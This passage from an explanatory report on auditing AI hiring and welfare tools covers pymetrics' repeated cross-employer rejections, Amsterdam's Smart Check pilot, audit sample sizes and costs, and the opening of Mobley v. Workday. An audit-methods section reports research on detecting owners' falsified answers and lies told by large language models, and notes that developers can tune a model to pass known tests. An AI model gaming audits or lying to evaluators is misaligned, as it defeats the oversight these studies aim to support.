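Because the records follow people across employers, the researchers could also examine whether pymetrics rejects the same people repeatedly, which no audit of a single employer can detect. Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days. The researchers also found 42 models in use at more than one company. Someone who applies to two companies that share a model therefore gets the same score from both.

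Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each decision were independent and every position rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would be about 3% (0.418⁴). Among those who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none, compared with less than 0.02% under the same rough calculation. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4% is about 21 people, but the gap is still far too large to be chance.

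A weak candidate might be rejected by every company even if each used a different tool, so shared software is not the only possible explanation. The researchers compared their results with the experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which applicants were rejected by every employer about as often as they would be if the decisions were independent. But Kline and colleagues had designed their fictitious applicants to be similarly appealing, so few would have been weak candidates everywhere. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of using one vendor from the effect of differences between real applicants. The researchers acknowledge that their lack of data on applicant quality affects this finding.

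The researchers also had pymetrics run its models on a random sample of applicants, including models for jobs those people had never applied for. This produced usable results for 939 people and 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each person. When the researchers limited the simulation to jobs related to each person's real applications, people needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

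### The terms of access

pymetrics provided the data voluntarily, under an agreement that Bommasani and colleagues published with their paper. pymetrics had 30 days to review a draft and could require the removal of confidential information, but it could not otherwise edit or veto the findings. It could delay publication for another 30 days to file a patent. As in the Northeastern contract, it could respond to negative findings by starting to fix the problems and having the paper document its efforts.

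These terms protected the researchers' conclusions better than their access. Either side could end the agreement on 30 days' notice. The researchers could not share the data, and when the agreement ended they had to stop using it and delete it within 24 hours. Access ran until 31 December 2025, several months before the paper appeared. Anyone who now wants to check the results needs new permission from the company.

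Lichtenberg reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026) that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. Marketplace could not reach pymetrics for its story *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds* either.

Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data or asking applicants their race. A vendor that collects no demographic data and gives researchers no access avoids this kind of scrutiny. They therefore suggest that legislators consider requiring access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for researchers who study very large online platforms.

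## Amsterdam's welfare check: fair in testing, biased in the live pilot

pymetrics approved its models using past players, who could differ from the people who later applied. Amsterdam used a more realistic test for Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. Before the model affected anyone, the city ran it on almost a year of real applications, found a bias and appeared to correct it. When the city then used the corrected model on new applicants, a bias appeared in the opposite direction.

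Most of the technical detail comes from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked on the story with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the joint account of the people involved.

### How Smart Check scored applications

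In Amsterdam's usual process, a caseworker reads each application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening, and wanted fewer investigations, with a higher proportion finding a real problem. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, because anyone who receives too much must pay it back. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), preventing debt mattered more to the city than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

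Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

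The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labelled more than half of these cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all beneficiaries in practice, so the training data was not representative. The model could also have learned any prejudice in the labels, which the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation.

### The first test

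The city chose to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and argued that using the false discovery rate would focus too narrowly on efficient predictions. The false positive share is also easier for an auditor to calculate, because it requires following up only the people the model flags, while the false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged people had sound applications.

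For the first test, the city ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts then re-investigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

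The figures that Lighthouse Reports gives for the original model show how much the choice of measure matters:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of sound cases, which was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. According to the labels, the remaining 47% and 60% were worth investigating.

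The model was also not very accurate. The same figures imply that it classified 58% of the non-Dutch cases correctly, slightly fewer than if it had flagged them all.

### Reweighting the training data

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained. It therefore reweighted the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others when the model learns. The standard method, as Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, describe it, has four steps:

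1. Count the training cases in each combination of group and label.
2. Calculate how many cases each combination would contain if group and label were unrelated.
3. Divide this expected number by the actual number to get a weight for every case in the combination.
4. Train the model again with each case counted according to its weight.

In symbols:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

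Suppose the training data contains 500 people from each group, and half of all the cases are worth investigating. Each combination should then contain 250 cases, but the actual numbers are different:

| | Worth investigating | Weight | Not worth investigating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western nationality | 200 | 1.25 | 300 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western nationality | 300 | 0.83 | 200 | 1.25 |

After weighting, every combination of nationality and label counts as 250 cases, so the training data no longer links the two. Amsterdam likewise gave less weight to non-Western applicants who were worth investigating and more to those who were not, and did the reverse for Western applicants.

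The correction appeared to work. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

But reweighting pushes a model towards flagging each group at the same rate, which does not necessarily equalise the share wrongly flagged. It can also close a gap by creating new mistakes. In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues where the smaller group had more real cases, the model missed 6 percentage points more of that group's cases after reweighting. These extra misses accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness, while overall accuracy barely changed. In Amsterdam, a missed problem would spare someone an investigation but could leave them with a debt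 later.

Those simulations assumed that the labels were correct. If Amsterdam's investigators had been too quick to find fault with non-Western applicants, reweighting may have corrected some of their bias. If the labels were right, reweighting trained the model to overlook real problems. The city could not tell from the labels alone which was the case.

The correction also substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates. It did the same to the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Flagging fewer sound non-Dutch applications would have narrowed the first three gaps in the table together, so Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another is too strong, even for groups with different base rates.

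Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants overall could still hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, puts its start in April. A flag did not automatically lead to rejection. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, one employee first checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third made the final decision.

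The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Both gaps were in the opposite direction in the first test. The city had built the model to reduce the number of investigations, but the number rose, and investigators were barely more likely to find a real problem than under the old process.

The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' account of the model's performance, which seems better supported because it rests on published tables of results, while the city's summary gives no figures. Lighthouse Reports also says the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot,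 so the city could not compare the two methods on the same applicants. The joint news story says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but that may refer to the employees who checked the model's results. Their checks would not show whom caseworkers would have flagged without the model.

The Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still contains pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do.

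### Why the result changed

The threshold is the most likely reason for the extra investigations. If a model learns from data in which half the cases have a problem, a score of 0.56 should mean a 56% chance of a problem. Among live applicants, problems are much rarer. If the true rate is 7%, and the applicants are otherwise similar, the odds at that score fall to:

0.56/0.44 × 0.07/0.93 ≈ 0.096

That is a chance of about 9%, and the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to get back to 56%. The 7% figure is a rough guide, because it is the share caseworkers flagged and the true rate is unknown. Still, Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it. But a low threshold produces more wrongful flags in every group, so it does not explain why the gaps changed direction.

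A change in the applicants might explain this, but a drop in the share with real problems would not be enough. Suppose the reweighted model wrongly flagged equal shares of all Dutch and all non-Dutch applicants in data where 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch cases were sound. Its false positive rate, the share of sound cases it flagged, would then have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. If those rates had stayed the same in a population where 95% of Dutch and 92% of non-Dutch cases were sound, the model would have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 27% more often than Dutch applicants. In the pilot, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often. The new applicants would also have had to differ in their features. For example, more Dutch applicants with sound claims might have had several addresses on file.

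Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality. That would not directly explain the result for women, since the city did not adjust for sex. Running the original model on the pilot's applications can only partly show whether reweighting overcorrected, because some applications that only the original model would have flagged were probably never investigated, so nobody knows whether those flags would have been wrong.

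The labels are another possible cause, because a flag counts as wrong only if an employee decides it is. Women and Dutch nationals also had more wrongful flags under the old process. Investigators might have been less inclined to find fault with these groups, which would have made more of the flags on them look wrong in both the pilot and the old process. The first test doesn't fit this explanation as well, though the experts in that test knew their decisions had no consequences. Having two investigators judge the same cases independently would show how much the labels depend on who assigns them.

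The gap may also be partly due to chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the gap would be about 22%, but z would be only 1.4, so the gap could easily be random. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the relative gap would be the same, but z would be 2.1, which is significant at the 5% level. The 22% figure alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the model was biased against women, and the city's description of its bias analysis as inconclusive is plausible.

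The threshold explains the rise in investigations well, but the evidence is not enough to determine how much of the reversal of the bias came from new applicants, reweighting, inconsistent labels or chance.

### Comparing the model with caseworkers

Before the pilot, the city had also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before deploying a model. Caseworkers were more likely to send women and Dutch nationals for needless investigations, while the original model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants. Without this comparison, the city might have assumed that the model had introduced any bias it showed.

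An auditor should compare the number of people affected as well as the ratio between groups. If caseworkers wrongly flag 3% of men and 4% of women, the relative gap is 33%. A model that wrongly flags 10% of men and 12.2% of women has a smaller relative gap of 22%, the same as in the pilot, but it wrongly flags about three times as many people in each group, and its absolute gap is 2.2 percentage points instead of 1.

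A result for one office's staff may not apply elsewhere. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, October 2026) reported on an internal analysis at UWV, the national benefits agency, which found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. This gap ran in the opposite direction from the one among Amsterdam's caseworkers. The gap alone does not show that surnames caused the difference, because the cases might have differed in other ways.

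### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". In April 2024 the council agreed not to extend or develop the project further.

De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. A longer trial would have helped with the small sample. If the true rates were 10% for men and 12.2% for women, the city would have needed about 3,200 men and 3,200 women, four times as many people as in the pilot, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Another year at the same pace would have added about 3,800 to 6,400 applications, depending on which dates are right. But the city could have collected evidence without exposing applicants to the model's mistakes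 by running the model in the background, as it did in the first test.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected that stopping it meant choosing to return to a biased process. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. In a 2024 draft letter to the council, the city listed safeguards such as having a second person check every decision and offering staff training on prejudice. It also said that staff do not ask about or record applicants' origin, which may protect applicants but makes bias by ethnic origin harder to measure. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

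Opponents of the project would have objected even if its results had been better. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, had called on the city to stop in March 2022, arguing that using so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and other variables but kept the model. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, said it had always called the existing process discriminatory. De Zwart advised the city to end the project in November 2023 because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it needed the algorithm.

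This dispute continues. Amnesty International said in June 2026 that it wanted a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms, and an immediate halt to that use until a ban took effect (van Trigt, 2026).

Ending live use was reasonable by the city's own criteria, because the model had neither reduced investigations nor met the city's condition on discrimination. Berkers and Chen are right that this does not make the old process fairer. To learn which was better, the city could have randomly assigned applications to the model or to caseworkers, and investigated a random sample of those not flagged.

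The city estimated it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. The total is uncertain because existing teams did much of the work. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, recalled a colleague suggesting that the city could instead have hired people to contact residents personally.

### Tests that the city ran for journalists

Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for documents, code and data under public records law in early 2023. It had fought for more than a year for similar material elsewhere, but Amsterdam complied immediately. The city was confident at the time that it had built a fair system. It handed over several versions of the model, so the journalists could invent an applicant and see how the score changed. To find out whom the model had wrongly flagged, they needed real applicants' records, which European data protection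 law prevented the city from giving them.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how journalists tested the model without access to the real data. The journalists wrote code and tests, city officials ran them on the data, and the city returned only group totals. Lighthouse Reports believes this was the first arrangement of its kind.

The totals came as confusion matrices, tables that count the people the model flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, passed correctly and passed wrongly. The city broke them down in eight ways, by gender, three age cut-offs, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. The matrices covered the training and test data, the first test and the pilot, for the model before and after reweighting. An auditor with these four counts can calculate any of the fairness measures in the earlier table, not just the one the owner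 prefers. The journalists found the bias against parents this way.

Each table covers only one trait, so the tables cannot show whether the model treated migrant women worse than other women, as de Zwart feared it might.

Lighthouse Reports also acknowledges that the city could have supplied incorrect or invented numbers. It saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched the city's unpublished internal reports. That is some reassurance, but those reports also came from the city, so they would not reveal an error in the underlying records.

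The city also could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, which matters because a model usually performs better on cases it was trained on. The new results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall conclusions were the same. An owner could avoid much of this trouble by saving the exact data, split, code and model version used for each result when it first runs the test.

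## What an audit costs in queries, access and money

Amsterdam's pilot scored nearly 1,600 applications, which may have been too few to rule out chance as the cause of the gap between men and women. An auditor can calculate beforehand how many applicants a test needs. That number determines the cost of querying the system with invented applicants, and often whether an audit with real applicants is possible.

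### How many people a test needs

The sample-size formula in the discussion of New York's rules begins with 7.84, which is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives it 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For 90% power the auditor would replace 0.84 with 1.28 and need about a third more people than this table shows:

| True selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed in each group |
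|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | 1,560 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.80 | 3,200 |
| 10% and 9% | 0.90 | 13,500 |

At the same impact ratio, auditing an employer that selects one applicant in ten takes about eight times as many people as auditing one that selects half. Halving the gap in selection rates between groups roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

Auditing combinations of race and sex requires more applicants, because each combination needs its own sample. New York's rules define 14 such combinations. An auditor who invents the applicants would need 14 × 385, or about 5,400, to detect a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%, and about 45,000 to detect a difference between 10% and 8%. Comparing the other 13 groups with the most-selected one also creates 13 chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level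 by 13, which raises the 1.96 in the formula to about 2.89 and the totals to about 9,500 and 80,000.

Applicant groups differ in size, so the smallest one determines how many applicants an audit needs. If the comparison group is very large, its rate is known almost exactly, so the smallest group needs only about half the number in the table. To compare rates of 50% and 40%, that is about 190 people, so a group that makes up 2% of applicants needs a pool of roughly 10,000. Census figures that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino reproduce put Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women at about 0.02% of New York's population. If applicants resembled the city's population, an auditor would need about a million applicants to test for bias against this group.

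Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to end the exemption that lets auditors leave out groups below 2%, because it excludes people the law is meant to protect. Ending it would put more ratios on employers' websites, but most of the new ones would be too imprecise to interpret.

Paired tests need fewer queries than unpaired tests. If d is the share of pairs in which the two candidates get different answers, and g is the gap to detect, the number of pairs needed is about 7.84 × d / g². GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 5.8% of the pairs that Gao, Jiang and Yan submitted. At that rate, an auditor could detect a gap of 2 percentage points with about 1,140 pairs, or 2,280 queries. Detecting the same gap without pairing would take about 7,000 queries.

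### The price of 48,000 queries

Gao and colleagues tested each model for racial bias with 24,024 pairs, or 48,048 queries. With that many, they could expect to detect a gap as small as 0.44 points in GPT-3.5-turbo.

Providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads:

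cost = queries × (tokens read × reading price + tokens written × writing price)

Prices vary widely between models and change often, so the estimates below use two assumed price lists, not any provider's. The cheap model costs $0.25 per million tokens read and $1 per million written, and the expensive one costs $5 and $25.

| What each query contains | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
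| Short profile (300 tokens), one-word answer | $4 | $78 |
| Full résumé and job advertisement (2,000 tokens), one-word answer | $24 | $490 |
| The same, with 1,000 tokens of reasoning before the answer | $72 | $1,700 |

On these assumptions, a university or a newspaper could afford to test several models. Submitting each résumé ten times to measure how inconsistent a model is would multiply the bill by ten. A finished hiring product is harder to test in bulk, because the vendor may limit the number of applications or require a new account for each one.

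### More queries or deeper access

Owners resist giving auditors access to a model's internals, so it matters how much that access would add to an audit and whether extra queries could replace it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied how much of the model the auditor sees, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power together.

One of their tasks was to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small neural networks on invented data with five features, one of which recorded group membership. They adjusted the training to produce a wide range of gaps. To act as the auditor, they trained another network, called a probe, on 1,155 of the models and their true gaps, then tested it on 253 others.

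For each model, the probe received 4 to 100 queries, half from each group, and the model's responses. At the lowest level of access, the responses included only the model's predictions. The researchers then added the raw score behind each prediction, followed by the model's three internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output. They varied computing power by using probes with 500 to 200,000 adjustable parameters.

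More queries cut the average error in the estimated gap by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access cut it by only 1 to 3 points. An error of 10 points is enough to mask a serious disparity or to show one that doesn't exist. With 100 queries and a large probe, predictions alone gave quite accurate estimates, and seeing inside the model added little.

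Goyal and colleagues' explanation is that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of a model's outputs, so the outputs contain what the auditor needs, and the main limit is how many of them the auditor collects. This reasoning should also hold for larger models, though the exact figures may not, because a network with five inputs is much simpler than a system that reads résumés.

The benefit of computing power may be due largely to the study's design. An auditor with several thousand queries can estimate the gap on a laptop by subtracting one average from the other. The probe had at most 100 queries and compensated by training on more than a thousand similar models with known gaps, a collection no real auditor has. The published charts also show the best of 64 runs at each setting, chosen by their results on the test models, so the reported errors are probably somewhat too low.

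A more important limit for bias audits is that the researchers drew the queries from the same distribution they used to define the true gap, so they never tested the probe on applicants who differed from the real ones. That difference is the main weakness of invented applicants, and neither more queries nor deeper access would remove it. The experiment therefore supports asking for more data only if the data resembles that of the people the system scores.

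### When the owner falsifies the answers

An auditor who relies on an owner's answers also has to consider that they might be false. Goyal and colleagues tested whether the probe could detect false answers, using 1,500 small networks of the same kind. For some queries, the developer reported the model's genuine response, and for others its response to a different input.

The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random falsified response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With predictions alone, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the raw score raised its average score by 0.08, the last internal layer added another 0.06, and the first layer another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

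Access was clearly the resource that mattered here, but these gains raised the average to only about 0.69, so a probe with full access still made many mistakes. An owner might also falsify the internal data. The researchers expect that to be harder because the data would have to be consistent across many layers, but an auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to detect it.

Their third task was to detect lies by four large language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With full access and the most data, the probe scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had been trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds, so an auditor can't rely on a probe trained on one kind of lie to detect others. More access or more data lowered the score on some of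 those other kinds.

These results partly support the case for deeper access that Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They point out that a developer who knows the test can change the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying problem. They also argue that the choice of queries biases the results, that queries rarely uncover unusual failures, and that an auditor who sees only outputs can't separate the model from the filters around it. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better methods than reading source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but the new experiment gives it some support for estimating an average gap from honest answers.

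The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Casper and colleagues mostly want to find and explain rare failures. They also want auditors to see "outside-the-box" information, such as documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. Goyal and colleagues did not vary any of this. Such information may be more useful for bias audits than access to the internal layers, since the disparities at pymetrics' clients and in Amsterdam's pilot emerged from records of how the systems had treated people.

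Casper and colleagues suggest protecting owners' technology by letting auditors run any analysis on a model through an interface that prevents copying, or by having them work in a secure room under legal obligations.

### Choosing queries and sharing them

Auditors can also save queries by choosing them well. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) describe a method that selects each batch according to what the earlier answers left uncertain. They measure how well a system ranks true cases above false ones, and estimate the gap in this accuracy between two groups:

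1. Query a small sample that includes both groups.
2. Train two small language models to reproduce the answers so far, one with the largest gap those answers allow and the other with the smallest.
3. Query the texts on which the two models disagree most.
4. Repeat until the largest and smallest gaps are close together, and take the midpoint as the estimate.

The researchers compared this with stratified sampling, which picks texts at random while keeping the groups in proportion. They ran each method 20 times and counted the queries it took for the average error to fall below a target:

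| System | Target error | Selected queries | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment filter with a deliberate bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Comment filter with a deliberate bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini inferring occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini inferring occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving in queries is 41-fold, but the 95% interval for stratified sampling in that row runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries, so the true factor could be closer to nine. The fivefold saving on GPT-4.1-mini is a better guide to auditing a commercial model, but the true gap there was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. The range between the largest and smallest gaps contained the true value only about a third of the time, although it usually missed by less than 0.01. Hartmann and colleagues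 therefore advise against treating the range as a guarantee when the small models differ greatly from the audited model.

The method also needs repeated training on graphics processors and about 50,000 texts whose group and correct answer are known, which hiring auditors seldom have. At one cent a query, the price of a full résumé on the expensive model above, the 5,800 queries saved in the best case are worth $58, and the training could easily cost more. The method is most useful where the system's owner limits the number of queries.

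Several auditors could instead divide the work. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, imagine hospitals, employers or charities that each hold a few sensitive records and cannot share them. Each auditor i queries the system with its own records and reports four counts: the people in each group, Aᵢ and Bᵢ, and how many of them received a positive decision, aᵢ and bᵢ. Adding the counts gives the gap for everyone:

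gap = Σaᵢ / ΣAᵢ − Σbᵢ / ΣBᵢ

This is exactly the result one auditor with all the records would get. An auditor working alone could get even the direction of the gap wrong, as many did when the researchers gave 20 auditors very different mixes of records.

Sharing an audit divides the queries among the auditors but doesn't reduce the total. In one test with 94,727 biographies, the group still submitted every one, an average of about 4,700 per auditor. The measured benefit is greater accuracy when some participants lie to make the system look fair. Auditors cannot check one another's records, and in the tests two dishonest participants among 22 were enough to make even the most unfair system pass. Biswas and colleagues therefore have auditors report in rounds and give less weight to anyone whose new counts are inconsistent with their own earlier ones. Across tests with one to 19 dishonest participants,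 this cut the average error by 78%, from 0.158 to 0.034, and the share of unfair systems that passed from 97% to 3%.

The protection was weakest for systems with a small gap, which passed in up to 20% of runs. It also assumes that the dishonest participants do not coordinate and that someone vets each auditor before admitting it. The combined figure pools all the records, so it could hide a disparity at one employer, as pooling did for pymetrics.

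### Official estimates and vendors' prices

Regulators have estimated what broader rules will cost, though not what a bias audit costs. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* puts the direct cost to businesses of the state's new privacy rules at $4.835 billion over ten years:

| Part of the rules | Cost over ten years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $3.438 billion | 71% |
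| Risk assessments | $621 million | 13% |
| Automated decisions | $448 million | 9% |
| Other changes | $328 million | 7% |

The agency expects the rules on automated decisions to apply to 5,233 businesses and cost them an average of about $86,000 each over the decade, or $8,600 a year. That money pays for notices, opt-outs and answers to people who ask how a decision was made. The document estimates that all the rules together will cost a typical business between $6,058 and $63,133 at first and then $19,750 a year. The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* gives slightly higher figures, up to $65,312 at first and $20,431 a year.

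An earlier version of the rules would have cost an estimated $9.725 billion. The agency lowered the estimate partly by revising its assumptions and partly by removing requirements, including some about discrimination. Under the draft, a company had to evaluate its system for discrimination before it could use certain exceptions to the right to opt out. The final rules require only that the system not discriminate unlawfully. A company can therefore save the cost of an evaluation, but it may then not know whether it complies.

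Prices for New York audits come from the companies that sell them. Langley (2026), in *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?*, advertises Bias Audit USA at $1,950 for one tool and $3,950 for two or three. Langley says other independent auditors charge $1,500 to $2,000 for one tool and large firms charge up to the middle five figures for complex work, though most publish no price. SOMA, another vendor, lists $9,000 for an audit and help with posting the results. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say their company's software performs audits for "a fraction of the cost" of a manual audit, but they give no figure.

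These prices are plausible for calculating selection rates from a client's spreadsheet, but they would not cover an examination of the system itself. Pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 to inspect its code and testing process, more than 50 times Langley's price for one tool.

Fines in New York are small by comparison. The first violation costs up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500, according to DataGuidance, a legal research service. If every day counts as a violation, 30 days without an audit could cost up to $44,000. Considering this fine alone, an employer would save money on average by buying the $1,950 audit if the chance of paying the full amount exceeded about 4%, or a $9,000 audit if it exceeded about 20%. The city's agency found one problem in its check of 32 companies, so some employers may reasonably guess that their own risk is lower. SOMA, which sells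 an audit, warns of six-figure liabilities.

Other laws carry larger fines. Cen and Alur's 2024 survey lists fines of up to $7,500 for each intentional violation of California's privacy law. It also lists fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the GDPR, which requires impact assessments for high-risk data processing.

### Costs that the fee leaves out

The auditor's fee may be the smaller part of an audit's cost. Suppose an employer buys a $1,950 audit, its staff spend 40 hours at $75 an hour extracting and checking records, and a lawyer spends 15 hours at $500 an hour reviewing the results before publication. The total is $12,450, of which the fee is 16%. The hours and rates are invented, but they illustrate why a cheaper audit might not save an employer much.

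Collecting demographic data adds to the cost. An employer has to design a survey, store the answers securely and, in Europe, justify collecting sensitive data. Many applicants will not answer. If 40% state their race, roughly the proportion in pymetrics' records, the employer needs about 960 applicants from each group to get 385 whose race is known. Adding applicants would not correct any bias in who answers.

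Audits also have to be repeated. In addition to the yearly audit New York requires, an employer needs a new one after any significant change to the tool, according to Langley. Records of an old version's decisions are weak evidence about a new version, and new records take time to accumulate. If an employer has 10,000 applicants a year and 5% are from a small group, it would take four or five months to get the 190 people from that group needed to detect a difference between rates of 50% and 40%. If the vendor updates the model every quarter, each version will be replaced before the employer has enough records. The employer could run each new version on old applications, as Ashby did before its audit, or use paired tests between annual audits to check for any new response to names.

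### Who pays, and what that does to independence

In New York, the employer or the vendor hires the auditor, and some employers pay for an audit without conceding that the law requires one. PwC hired an outside auditor, who finished in May, but reserves the right to argue that the law does not cover its tool (*Independent Bias Audit*, 2026).

The city requires auditors to be independent, but they depend on the client for their fee, the data and next year's contract. An auditor who reports an awkward result may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. The problem is probably worse for small firms, because each client provides a larger share of their income. According to Bias Audit USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, which cites a 2025 academic study, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI produced over half of the published audits. These firms can better afford to lose a client, but a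 flaw in their methods would affect many of the published audits.

Researchers who raise their own money don't depend on the company they audit for funding, but they get less access. Ali and colleagues spent $8,500 on Facebook advertisements without needing Meta's permission, but they could not see how its system worked. Northeastern University reduced the conflict of interest by having pymetrics pay the full price before the company saw the findings.

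Other industries have rules that limit auditors' conflicts of interest. Cen and Alur note that public bodies oversee financial auditors in the US and Britain, and that under the EU's Digital Services Act an auditor may not examine the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who are paid by the companies they audit, suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small random sample of audited systems and run each one to check that the client's data was genuine. This would make submitting false data riskier for every employer, including those never chosen. But if each re-examination cost as much as the pymetrics audit and the city chose one system in 20, the checks would add an average of about $5,200 per audit, more than twice what Langley charges for the audit itself. The city would have to bill employers or find the money elsewhere.

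## Mobley v. Workday: what a court needs beyond an audit

Judges can order companies to hand over records that outside auditors rarely see. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in San Francisco, job applicants have sought such records from Workday, whose software collects and screens applications for more than 11,500 organisations. They have received much less than they asked for, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

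### From one applicant to a proposed nationwide class

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. By his account, he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017, and every employer turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. In February 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers.

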